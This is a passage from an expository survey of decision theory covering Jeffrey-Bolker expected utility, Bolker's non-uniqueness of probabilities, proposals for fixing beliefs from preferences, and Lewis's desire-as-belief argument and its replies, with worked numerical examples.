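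Something else must therefore connect the numbers in the theorem to the mind, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that nothing suitable is available. The evidence is against the connection being a fact about human psychology, because people's choices often violate expected utility theory. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Beliefs also affect much besides preference. People who know that cockroaches are harmless may leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

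Alternatively, the connection might hold by definition, with "utility" meaning whatever makes the formula fit. Every impulse and bad habit would then count as part of a person's utility, and Meacham and Weisberg think the concept would lose most of its interest. A dieter who gives in and eats cake would be maximizing expected utility by definition, and it would be hard to say what he had done wrong. This criticism applies to the broad sense of utility common in decision theory.

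*Preference* suggests a reply. Nobody has numbers written in their head, so a claim that someone's utility for a concert is 0.75 has to rest on some fact that isn't numerical. Choices are an obvious candidate, because we attribute goals to people mainly to explain what they do. Scientists used the expansion of mercury to measure temperature in much the same way. This is a good answer to the complaint that the numbers are artificial, but a weaker answer to the complaint about relying on choices alone, because physicists could check mercury against other thermometers. With people, the other evidence would include what they say and what they fear, and the theorems don't use it.

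In his 2001 defence, David Christensen gives up the idea that preferences determine beliefs. He proposes instead that an ideally rational agent would rather have a good prize depend on the event she thinks more likely. If her preferences should also satisfy the axioms, then her degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg reject this defence too. The case of Mr. Smith is a further problem for it. He thinks his wife's survival and her death equally likely but would still rather bet on her survival, which is not irrational. Christensen's principle holds only for prizes that are worth the same in both events, which is the assumption Aumann questioned.

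Ramsey himself moved away from the psychological reading of his theory. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility, rather than as a description of their psychology. On this reading, the theorem specifies which beliefs, desires and preferences fit together. Mr. Smith's bets fit a belief of either 1/2 or 2/3, so asking him would be a better way for his wife to find out which he holds.

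## Jeffrey and Bolker: probability and utility assigned to the same events

Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank bets that attach any consequence to any state, and Mr. Smith's bets showed how misleading such a ranking can be. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey had the agent rank only events that might be true, much as one might rank items of news. He treated acts, states and outcomes all as events. "I swim with friends", "I get cramp" and "it is sunny" are all sets of possible worlds, and each has both a probability and a utility. Jeffrey called the utility of an event its desirability.

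Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that Jeffrey's theory is appealing because it lets a person keep her actual beliefs about what causes what. Other theories require her to rank gambles such as "fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads". No coin toss can settle the weather, so she has to imagine a world in which causes work differently. In Jeffrey's theory, she need only rank the events in a Boolean algebra (a collection of events closed under "and", "or" and "not"), excluding the impossible event.

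### Averaging and adding

For two events that exclude each other, Jeffrey's rules are

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The second rule is the one that put the utility of "the parcel arrives" between the utilities of arriving late and arriving on time. It looks quite unlike the first, but multiplying both sides by P(A or B) removes the fraction. If we define the probability-weighted utility of an event as Q(E) = P(E)U(E), the second rule becomes

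Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B)

so P and Q both add, and the utility of any event is the ratio Q/P.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will swim with friends today, and a 0.1 chance that she will get a cramp if she does.

| Event | P | U | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| She swims, no cramp | 0.18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| She swims, cramp | 0.02 | −5 | −0.1 |
| She swims | 0.2 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| She doesn't swim | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
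| She swims or she doesn't | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In the P and Q columns, the third row is the sum of the first two, and its utility is 1.7 / 0.2 = 8.5. The event in the last row is certain, so its utility of 3.3 is the value of her situation as it stands. Learning that she will swim would be good news, because 8.5 is more than 3.3.

We can draw each event as an arrow that goes P units to the right and Q units up. Placing the arrows of two mutually exclusive events end to end gives the arrow for "one or the other". A steeper arrow means a better event, but an arrow's height is a poor guide to how good the event is. For example, swimming and not swimming have almost the same Q, because not swimming is much less attractive but four times as likely.

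Unlike a probability, Q can be negative and depends on where we put the zero of utility. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the theory of rational agents, pointed out in 2009 that both differences can be removed. If we add 5 to all the swimmer's utilities, no Q is negative, and dividing each Q by their total of 8.3 makes them sum to 1. Swimming then has a Q of about 0.33 and not swimming about 0.67. Formally, these values are a second probability distribution over the same events, and the ratio Q/P still ranks the events correctly: about 1.63 for swimming and 0.84 for not swimming. Shoham and La Mura built networks on the same ratio.

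Some philosophers object to giving one's own acts a probability. This usually does no harm, because the probability cancels when utility is calculated. If the swimmer thought she had a 0.4 chance of swimming, both P and Q would double for that event and its utility would still be 8.5. But Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, notes that once she is certain to swim, every alternative has a probability of zero and no defined utility. She then cannot say that her second choice was better than her third, although people often justify decisions that way.

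### Bolker's axioms

Jeffrey's rules start from the numbers. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem that starts from the ranking, which Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presented to philosophers. In plain words, his axioms are:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two events, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Continuity: if a series of growing or shrinking events closes in on a limit, their places in the ranking close in on the limit's place.
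- Averaging: if A and B exclude each other and A is better, "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If they are equally good, "A or B" is as good as either.
- Impartiality: a certain test of whether two equally good events are equally likely gives the same answer whichever third event the agent uses for it.

The test compares how much two equally bad outcomes lower the value of the same good news. Suppose the robot's parcel may go missing in Leeds, with probability 0.2, or in York, with probability 0.1, and either loss has a utility of 0. It arrives on time with probability 0.6 and a utility of 1. The news "lost in Leeds or on time" is then worth 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and "lost in York or on time" is worth 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. The second is worth more because a loss in York is less likely. If the designers were indifferent between the two, the losses would have to be equally likely.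 Impartiality requires the test to give the same result if they replace "on time" with "late", or with anything else that excludes both losses and isn't equally bad.

Broome concedes that the impartiality axiom makes sense mainly to someone who already accepts expected utility, and argues that Savage's fourth postulate has the same weakness. In his slides for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour (Bolker 1998, in *The Logic of Decision*), Bolker compares impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". A ranking can satisfy averaging without impartiality, but then no P and Q will represent it. However, Bolker doesn't need von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Independence concerns mixtures at any chances one likes, while averaging concerns events combined at the probabilities they already have.

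Ordering is hard to satisfy, since nobody has compared every pair of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the usual defence, which follows Jeffrey: a rational person's preferences may have gaps, as long as she could fill them without breaking the other rules.

Bolker also assumed that the algebra is atomless, meaning that any event divides into smaller ones. Swimming divides into swimming with cramp and swimming without it, swimming with cramp divides into cases where the swimmer drowns and cases where the swimmer doesn't, and so on without end. No event fully describes how things are, so the utility of every event depends on belief. Bolker's version of the theory therefore replaces the utility function over states with one over events, and has no underlying states. Broome thinks this fairly reflects how people value things, but allows that complete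 possible worlds might be an exception.

### How much the preferences leave open

Savage's axioms determine an agent's probabilities uniquely. Bolker's don't. If P and U represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′ = P(cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions: ad − bc is positive, cU + d is positive for every event, and P′ gives the certain event a probability of 1. Bolker also proved that there are no other representations. According to Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, it was the logician Kurt Gödel who suggested this structure to Jeffrey.

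In terms of P and Q, the new pair is P′ = cQ + dP and Q′ = aQ + bP. P and Q are additive, so P′ and Q′ are too, and the averaging rule still holds. U′ ranks events in the same order as U because its slope with respect to U, (ad − bc) / (cU + d)², is positive. Setting c to 0 and d to 1 gives a positive affine transformation of utility and keeps the probabilities the same, while any other value of c changes them.

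Abram Demski, who researches the theory of AI agents, illustrates this with a traveller at a fork in the road. In L-world, the left road leads to a golden city and the right road to badlands full of bandits. In R-world, the right road leads to a pleasant village and the left road to a swamp. The traveller thinks both worlds equally likely and doesn't yet know which road she will take, so there are four equally likely cases. The table applies Bolker's formula with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

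| Event | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left road, L-world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Right road, L-world | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right road, R-world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left road, R-world | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |
| Left road | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.222 |
| Right road | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.286 |

The left road is better on both sets of numbers, and every other comparison between events is also the same. But the beliefs differ, because on the original numbers the traveller's choice of road was no evidence about the world. On the new numbers, the probability of L-world is 0.375 / 0.5625, or two-thirds, if she goes left, and 0.125 / 0.4375, or about 0.29, if she goes right. With c = −0.5 the correlation would be reversed, and going left would be evidence for R-world.

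Here c can be any number between −1 and 1, so her probability for "left road, L-world" could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Her preferences don't even settle the order of events by likelihood. On an infinite algebra like Bolker's, two probability functions that put all events in the same order must be the same function (Steele and Stefánsson 2025, *Notes to Decision Theory*), so two different functions that fit the same preferences must order some events differently.

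The formula multiplies each event's probability by cU + d, so two equally good events keep the same ratio of probabilities. An event as good as the certain event keeps its probability. L-world and R-world each have a utility of 0, the same as the traveller's situation as a whole, so each keeps its probability of 0.5.

With b = 0 and a = 1, the formula multiplies each probability by a factor and divides the utility by the same factor, as with Mr. Smith and risk-neutral probabilities. For Mr. Smith, the factor could be any positive number in each state because all his bets covered the same states and the total probability was always 1. Jeffrey's rule divides by each event's probability, which varies between events, so only factors of the form cU + d preserve the ranking here.

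### Acts as evidence

The traveller's new beliefs look odd because taking a road can't change which world she is in. But Jeffrey's rule treats her choice as evidence about which world that is, just as it treated the choice in the Newcomb problem as evidence. Broome uses a similar example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which you and your twin each act nice or nasty. If both are nice you get 5 each, and if both are nasty you get 1 each. If only one is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other nothing. So whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. But suppose your twin does whatever you do nine times in ten. By Jeffrey's rule, being nice then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and being nasty 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

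Broome accepts that a self-interested person should be nasty, but he defends Jeffrey's theory by reinterpreting it as a measure of how good it would be for something to be true. In that sense it would be better for you to be nice. You would be pleased to learn that you were going to be nice, since your twin probably would be too. Broome thinks a government considering what is good for people may want valuations of this kind, even where they are not a guide to what each person should do. It is sensible to separate valuation from decision in this way, but doing so gives up Jeffrey's original claim to have a theory of decision.

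The distinction also limits the freedom that Bolker found. Suppose a woman thinks sun and rain equally likely, and is equally likely to hold a picnic or stay at home in either weather. The picnic is worth 1 in the sun and −1.2 in the rain, and staying at home is worth 0.1 in both. She should stay at home, because its expected utility is 0.1 and the picnic's is −0.1. Bolker's formula with a = 1, b = 0, c = −0.5 and d = 1 gives a sunny picnic a probability of 0.125 and a utility of 2, and a rainy picnic a probability of 0.4 and a utility of −0.75. Staying at home is then worth about 0.105 in either weather. Under Jeffrey's rule she should still stay at home, because on these numbers a picnic is strong evidence of rain.

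A causal decision theorist would reply that picnics don't cause rain, and would use the overall probability of sun for both acts. That probability is now 0.3625, so the picnic's expected utility is 0.3625 × 2 − 0.6375 × 0.75, or about 0.25, and she would go. The two sets of numbers always lead to the same choices under Jeffrey's rule, but can lead to different choices under the causal rule.

### Ways of fixing the probabilities

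The freedom disappears if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. If c is 0.01 and d is 1, for example, an event with a utility of −101 would get a negative probability, which is not allowed. A smaller positive c gives the same result for events with even lower utilities, and a negative c does so for events with high enough utilities. So c must be 0, which makes the probabilities unique.

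Savage's theory can't allow unlimited utilities, because an agent could combine ever better prizes into a gamble of infinite value. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because its agent can't make up gambles at will. But it is hard to say what it would mean for utilities to be unlimited. If they are unlimited in only one direction, a different choice of a, b, c and d represents the same preferences with limited utilities. Broome finds that Jeffrey's own condition for utilities unlimited in both directions has no intuitive meaning. It therefore seems unwise to rely on that condition to settle what someone believes.

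Joyce instead starts with two rankings, one of what the agent prefers and one of what she thinks more likely, and proves that together they determine a unique probability function. The traveller would report directly that "left road, L-world" and "right road, L-world" are equally likely, which rules out the new numbers in the table. His theorem also covers rankings of events under a supposition, so evidential and causal decision theorists can both use it, with different accounts of what supposing an act involves.

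Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, uses only preferences but extends them to conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip is off". Savage's acts are bundles of these prospects. In the picnic example, Bradley's rule values the bundle "a picnic if it is sunny, and a picnic if it rains" at −0.1 on the old numbers and about 0.25 on the new ones, while the matching bundle for staying at home is worth about 0.1 on both. Her ranking of the two bundles therefore reveals which numbers are hers. Savage's formula holds for bundles and Jeffrey's for plain events, so Bradley treats the two theories as parts of one. This requires an unusual logic, because Bradley takes the degree of belief in "if X, then Y" to be the probability of Y given X, and conditionals that behave like this can't all belong to an ordinary Boolean algebra.

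Samet and Schmeidler address the gap by starting from Savage's framework. In their example, Eve has sent a paper to a journal, which may reject it, ask for a revision or accept it. Her act is now fixed, so each state determines the consequence, and she can rank events by how pleased she would be to learn of them. She might hope that Alice rather than Bob handles the paper, because Alice is more likely to accept it.

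Seven axioms, some close to Savage's and some to Bolker's, guarantee that a probability and a utility represent this ranking. As in Bolker's theorem, more than one pair does so. Suppose the three results are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 give the same ranking. Samet and Schmeidler call the second pair more optimistic, because it gives better results a higher probability, and more content, because utility rises less from a revision to an acceptance. An observer can't distinguish between a hopeful author who would be fairly satisfied with a revision and a less hopeful one who badly wants an acceptance.

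The ambiguity goes away when Eve's act can vary. The same state might bring acceptance at one journal and rejection at another. An observer who raised the state's probability because it brings acceptance at the first journal would have to lower it for the second, but Samet and Schmeidler require judgements of likelihood to be the same for both. With this and two other consistency axioms, one probability-utility pair represents all of Eve's rankings, and the probability is unique. However, the proof needs a very wide range of acts, including some that no journal offers, which brings back much of what Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

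Samet and Schmeidler's approach would have helped Mrs. Smith in one respect. Under one of their axioms, once Eve knows the consequence, no further news makes any difference to her. Mr. Smith's ranking would violate this axiom if the observer took "$100" to be a full consequence, since Mr. Smith would much rather learn "$100 and she lives" than "$100 and she dies". The observer would then know that he had described the consequences in too little detail, which he could not learn from bets. Samet and Schmeidler admit that such rankings aren't choices, and suggest that economists could draw on what people report about their lives and wishes, or even on brain signals.

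### Is the line between belief and value a convention?

Nesov and Demski conclude from Bolker's result that, because many pairs of P and U fit the same preferences, the division between them depends partly on how we choose to describe the agent. Demski compares this to choosing the axes on a map, where the arrows matter but we can choose, within limits, which directions to label "probability" and "utility". Nesov regards an agent's prior probabilities, those it holds before seeing any evidence, as half of its preferences. On this view, nobody could choose the right priors for a machine acting on people's behalf without also knowing what those people value.

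The second part of Nesov's argument shows that the division isn't wholly free. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. If the three exclude each other and are equally likely, "A or C" must be better than "B or C". But if A has a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 1, B has 0.6 and 0.8, and C has 0.3 and 0, then "A or C" has a utility of 0.25 and "B or C" about 0.53. Someone with these preferences can't consider the three events equally likely, whatever her utilities are. A ranking of events therefore contains information about belief, though not enough to determine it.

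Critics accept the mathematics but question what it shows. Some object that a ranking alone doesn't make the denominator of Q/P a probability in the ordinary sense. If a theorist splits the ranking into two parts and calls one of them "probability", we should expect that he could have split it differently. Others follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the laws of probability from requirements on consistent reasoning, without using preferences. Joyce calls it wrong-headed to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire. He thinks this makes practical advantage the standard for belief, and forces theorists to impose far stronger conditions on people's preferences than rationality requires.

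Evidence from outside the agent's preferences also counts against treating the division between probability and utility as a convention. If half of all travellers who take the left road turn out to be in L-world, then 1/2 was a better forecast than 2/3, even though both fit the traveller's preferences equally well. Nesov grants part of this, saying that probability is much more distinct from utility when we begin with a world and only a vague idea of how to act in it, and that the two mix freely only when an agent's way of deciding is already given. Bolker's theorem is about the second situation. It shows that preferences between events don't reveal exactly what someone believes, but it doesn't settle whether there is a fact about what she believes.

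### Doing without utilities for whole worlds

Demski also uses the framework to reject two assumptions that many people who work on rational agents make: that an agent's utility is a function of complete physical worlds, and that a computer could in principle calculate it. People care about friends, beauty and money, and would have no idea how to evaluate a list of every particle in the universe. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can give a utility to the event "my friend recovers" directly, without evaluating complete worlds, as long as that utility is consistent with the utilities of the more detailed events the event covers.

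His example against the second assumption is a button that gives a utility of 10 if it is pressed on any day and −10 if it is never pressed. If we write a world as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press, no program can calculate the utility of the all-zero string, because it would have to keep reading forever in case a 1 appeared. The expected utility may still be easy to calculate. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, and 1/2 to never pressing. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two. Pressing now gives a utility of 10, so the agent presses.

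In a published reply, one critic changed the example so that someone picks a computer program at random and the button goes down on the day the program finishes running, if it ever does. Each day's result is easy to compute. But the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that no program can compute the probability that the button ever goes down, and the expected utility depends on that probability. Moving from worlds to events therefore helps in Demski's case but not in general. The critic also doubted that anyone needs utilities like these, since some of them allow no best plan.

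The two sides are closer on physical worlds than they first appear. The critic would define utility over people or whatever else the agent cares about, and leave the agent to learn how physics gives rise to them. Savage's small worlds, such as the one with a single brown egg, didn't describe every particle either. Demski answers that people don't have one settled list of things they care about. Someone may think like an economist on one occasion and differently on another, and reconciling the two is philosophical work with no obvious end. If so, a fixed set of states is an idealization even in a small world. Jeffrey's axioms don't explain how to reconcile these ways of thinking, so Demski turns to a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should revise its expectations.

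Others value the framework because an agent that is part of the world needs beliefs about itself. Jeffrey treats "I will take the left road" as an ordinary event, whereas Savage's states leave out the agent's own act.

### Combining and refining preferences

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if each person's preferences and society's preferences all follow expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society's utility is a sum of individual utilities. Broome tested this in Jeffrey's theory and found that society's Q is a weighted sum of the individuals' Qs if the certain event is set at zero for everyone and people's preferences are at least slightly independent of each other. Because utility is Q divided by P, utilities add up in the same way only if everyone's probabilities can be made to agree.

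Broome needs two much stronger assumptions to guarantee that. Everyone's utilities must be unbounded above and below, and for each level of one person's preferences, there must be an event at that level that leaves everyone else exactly as well off as before. Without these assumptions, he finds counterexamples.

A more recent use of Jeffrey's framework concerns people who haven't worked out what they want. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first, more for one seems to mean less for the other. On reflection, the arborist realizes that she wants the seeds and the baker that he wants the rind, so each can have nearly everything they care about. Jeffrey's framework suits this example because "we divide the orange" is an event that the agents can split into more detailed events, each with its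 own probability and utility.

Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5. She expects further thought to distinguish two ways of dividing it, one worth 8 and the other 2, but she doesn't yet know which is which. If both ways are equally likely, they average 5, which matches her current valuation. After thinking, she can pick the one worth 8. London and Mohseni prove that refining one's best option always has positive expected value if reflection costs nothing, the option's current utility equals its expected utility after reflection, and the refined options might differ in value. When reflection has a cost and each round brings a smaller expected gain than the last, the agent should stop once the expected gain from another round falls below its cost.

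The gain comes from being able to choose between the versions. If the arborist discovered that she wanted the seeds but had to accept whichever half the baker handed her, she would be no better off. Her basic values need not have changed, because "divide the orange" covered several possibilities, as "late" did for the robot's designers.

London and Mohseni extend the result to conflicts. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a refinement by either player raises the expected total payoff of the best equilibrium, provided the players think the refined payoffs might not be exactly opposed. That excludes chess and poker, where the rules keep the payoffs opposed. In bargaining, both sides expect to gain if they may turn out to value different parts of the prize. In the extreme case, where each wants only the part the other doesn't, both payoffs double.

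Their account of Bolker's theorem is narrower than the theorem itself, because they allow only a change of zero and unit for utility, with a matching change of scale for probability. This affects how we should read their first condition. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 1, the arborist's utilities of 8, 2 and 5 become about 4.44, 1.67 and 3.33. With equal weights, the first two now average only 3.06, which is less than the 3.33 for the undivided option. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give an average of 3.33, so the condition holds for the new utilities only if the probabilities change with them.

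## Lewis's argument that a desire is not a belief about what is good

In Jeffrey's theory each event has both a probability and a utility. A bolder proposal makes the utility itself a probability. Perhaps how much an agent wants A just is how likely she thinks it that A would be good:

U(A) = P(A is good)

If a desire were a belief about what is good, a woman who is 90% sure that a bypass would be good for her town would want the bypass to degree 0.9. The philosopher David Lewis called this view the desire-as-belief thesis in 1988 and set out to refute it. If it were true, an agent would need only one set of numbers, because her utilities would be some of her probabilities.

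### Hume and direction of fit

David Hume wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. Lewis's *Desire as belief II* (1999, first published in 1996) takes this to mean that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs. Some of Hume's passions are calm, so a cool sense of duty counts as a desire too. Hájek and Pettit's *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) explains that Hume also denied that any belief requires a matching desire, even in a perfectly rational person. The desire-as-belief thesis contradicts this, because it implies that a rational person who was sure it would be good to help an old lady across the road would have to want to help her.

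Philosophers often defend Hume's separation with the idea of direction of fit. Suppose a farmer believes that her seedlings are covered and finds them bare. Her belief is false, and she should give it up. If she instead wants them covered, finding them bare doesn't make her desire mistaken, and she goes to fetch a sheet. We should revise a belief when it doesn't fit the world, whereas we try to change the world when it doesn't fit a desire. According to *Direction of Fit* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, some philosophers have used this contrast to support Hume's claim that no belief, even a moral one, can motivate action by itself.

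Under the desire-as-belief thesis, one mental state would have both directions of fit. The woman's confidence that the bypass is good would be more or less accurate depending on the facts, and would also move her to campaign for it. Lewis was willing to describe the thesis this way, but he objected that no state could keep both roles as the agent learned more.

Lewis's argument matters to Hume's followers as well as his opponents. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that the thesis Lewis attacks concerns what rationality requires, so a follower of Hume can accept that rational people's desires match their beliefs about value. Someone who thinks that value depends on the person could read "A is good" as "A would satisfy my considered desires". Lewis's proof also applies to this reading, because it treats "A is good" only as an event with a probability.

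### The proof

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so Lewis assumes that utilities do too. His 1988 proof concerns evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making her certain of anything. The probability of "A is good" changes linearly with the shift, but the utility of A changes as a ratio of two linear functions, because Jeffrey's rule divides by P(A). The probability and the utility can therefore stay equal only in trivial cases.

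Lewis later thought this proof needlessly complicated. His 1996 version has five steps:

1. If rationality requires the thesis, it holds both before and after an agent learns something.
2. Learning A doesn't change the utility of A. By Jeffrey's rule, U(A) is an average over the states in which A is true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Someone who has just learned A still gives those states the same weights.
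3. After she learns A, her probability that A is good is P(A is good | A). By the thesis, this must now be the utility of A.
4. Since that utility hasn't changed, P(A is good | A) = P(A is good). Whether A is true and whether A is good must therefore be independent.
5. Learning "A or A is good" destroys this independence.

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the town will build the bypass, and a 50% chance that the bypass would be good, whether or not the town builds it. She then learns only that the town will build it or that it would be good, or both.

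| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built, and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(good) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(good, given built) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The news rules out only a case in which the town doesn't build the bypass, so she learns nothing about what the bypass would be like if built. The bypass's utility stays at 1/2. But her probability that it is good has risen to 2/3, and the thesis requires the two to be equal.

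The 1988 proof gives the same result for less certain news. If an unreliable source raises her probability for "built or good" from 0.75 to only 0.9, each of the first three cases has a probability of 0.3. The probability that the bypass is good is 0.6, but its utility is still 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

Requiring only that desire and belief roughly match does not help either. If she had learned instead that the bypass would not be both built and good, her probability that it was good would have fallen to 1/3, and her probability that it was good given that the town built it would have fallen to 0. Hájek and Pettit note that gaps like these can be large and go in either direction.

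### What the proof assumes

The argument needs several assumptions besides the thesis itself:

- Utilities follow Jeffrey's averaging rule.
- The agent revises her probabilities by conditioning on what she learns, and she could learn any event that has a probability above zero.
- The utilities of full states don't depend on her beliefs, so learning A leaves the utility of A unchanged. Critics call this condition invariance.
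- "A is good" refers to the same event before and after she learns something.
- All four cases in the table start with a probability above zero.

The last is hard to give up. Williams (2010) remarks in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that a thesis holding only when one of the four was impossible would already have failed.

Williams thinks the argument's weakest point is the assumption that the agent could learn any event whatsoever. Even if all learning is by conditioning, "built or good" mixes a fact with a value judgement, and perhaps nobody ever learns that and nothing more. This reply is reasonable, but its defenders still need to explain which events people can learn.

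Others replace Jeffrey's rule. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) proposes measuring desire by causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by what an act would bring about. Learning A can then change A's utility, so the second step of the proof fails. Williams shows that the contradiction returns for an agent who knows the objective chances, if causal decision theory defines its weights by those chances. One formulation, which Joyce favours, avoids the contradiction, but Williams objects to it on other grounds.

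### Goodness given that A is true

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changed the thesis so that the utility of A is the probability that A is good given A:

U(A) = P(A is good | A)

In the bypass example this is 1/2 before and after the news, which matches the utility. The proof does not apply to this formula because conditioning on A a second time has no effect.

In Campbell's reconstruction (*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, 2017), Lewis argued that Price's formula amounts to U(A) = P(G | A), where G is the event that something objectively good happens. Lewis called this view "Desire by Necessity" and did not try to refute it. But it gives every rational agent the same ultimate goal, whereas the opponent Lewis had in mind allowed rational people with the same evidence to want different things.

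Campbell replies that G could differ between agents, so one resident's G might be quiet streets and another's quick journeys. This restores the variety, but a follower of Hume could say that a personal G is just the resident's basic desire, and that the formula merely calculates how likely she is to get it. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* presents a proof that the formula can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, which may be a further problem for it.

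Campbell also disputes the original proof. He argues that if the thesis is true, the probability of "A is good" must always equal the probability that a good state of affairs obtains given A. The four-way table would then be wrong, because it treats "the bypass is good" as an event that can be true or false separately from "the town builds it", and learning "built or good" could not make the two numbers differ.

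But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no ordinary event can have a probability that always equals a conditional probability. The arithmetic is much the same as before. Ruling out a case in which A is false can change the probability of an event, but it leaves every probability given A unchanged. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and a controversial one. Still, anyone who accepts Campbell's rescue can no longer treat "A is good" as a set of states like any other, just as Bradley could not for "if it rains tomorrow, the trip is off".

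### Letting the meaning of "good" change

Lewis argues against the thesis that for each A there is one proposition, "A is good", whose probability matches the utility of A for every rational agent at every time. Hájek and Pettit propose instead that for each agent at each time there is some proposition whose probability matches the utility of A, and that this proposition may change when she learns something. They call such a proposition indexical because what it refers to depends on whose it is, as with the word "I".

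Some theories of ethics already treat goodness like this. If "the bypass is good" means "I approve of the bypass", the sentence is about whoever says it. Its content may also change when the speaker's beliefs change. If it does, the proof fails, because the event whose probability rose to 2/3 may no longer be the one the sentence describes.

Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, because with no restriction on the choice of proposition, it needs only an event with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that the move succeeds even if it is easy, and that it may not be so easy. After the news, for example, the woman has three cases with a probability of 1/3 each. If she draws no finer distinctions, every event has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so none can match a utility of 1/2.

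The more serious problem concerns disagreement. If she calls the bypass good and her neighbour denies it, each is reporting an attitude, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they are built alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that something has gone wrong in one of them, which gives them a reason to argue. They think this works better for "right" than for "good". On one view, the right act is the one with the greatest expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities. Which act is right for her then depends on her evidence, so two people who disagree about it have an obvious reason to compare information.

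The indexical version considerably weakens the analogy with probability, though. Each utility equals some probability at each moment, but there is no longer one event that the agent judges more or less likely as she learns.

### Separating facts from values

Lewis defended invariance by pointing out that a full state specifies everything relevant, including which things are good. He imagined a state in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer it forever. He valued this state highly because it is good by its own standard. His belief that pain is not good made the state extremely improbable but didn't lower its value.

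Bradley and List (2009) show in *Desire-as-belief revisited* that the thesis and invariance can both hold if we separate facts from values. They describe each state as a pair: one part gives all the facts and the other specifies what is good. The pair's probability is the product of its parts' probabilities. The first column of the bypass table has this form, since each 1/4 is 1/2 × 1/2. If the woman learns only facts, such as that the town will build the bypass, her probability that it is good stays at 1/2. "Built or good" isn't purely factual, so it isn't admissible evidence.

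This saves the equation but has a serious drawback, because no factual discovery may ever change the agent's views about value. She couldn't learn what is good from a wise friend, since "my friend thinks this is good" is itself a fact. Bradley and List also think the thesis is least objectionable when it covers only complete factual descriptions. "The town builds a bypass" is far from complete, because the bypass could bring quiet streets or a flood, and learning which should affect whether she thinks it good.

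If facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List would give up invariance instead. Their example is an athlete who is bad at the 100 metres and good at the high jump, and so prefers worlds where athletic excellence depends more on jumping than on sprinting. If she learned that she was going to run a fast 100 metres, she might prefer the opposite. Her valuation of full states, which include standards of excellence, would then have changed with her beliefs.

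Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance for another reason. Jeffrey's utility measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and something already known is not news. In the earlier example, swimming was worth 8.5 and the swimmer's situation as a whole was worth 3.3. If we always set the zero at the value of her situation as a whole, swimming is worth 5.2 before she learns that she will swim and 0 afterwards. If we keep the utilities of full states fixed, as Lewis did, swimming stays at 8.5 and the value of her situation rises to 8.5. Both scales order the states the same way, so this part of the dispute is about where to put the zero.

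The simple thesis still fails if we move the zero of the utility scale. On the news scale, all events that the agent knows to be true have the same utility, so she would have to think a known disaster exactly as likely to be good as a known triumph. Bradley and Stefánsson defend versions of the thesis that allow degrees of goodness and let the content of propositions about value vary.

### Confidence and degree of goodness

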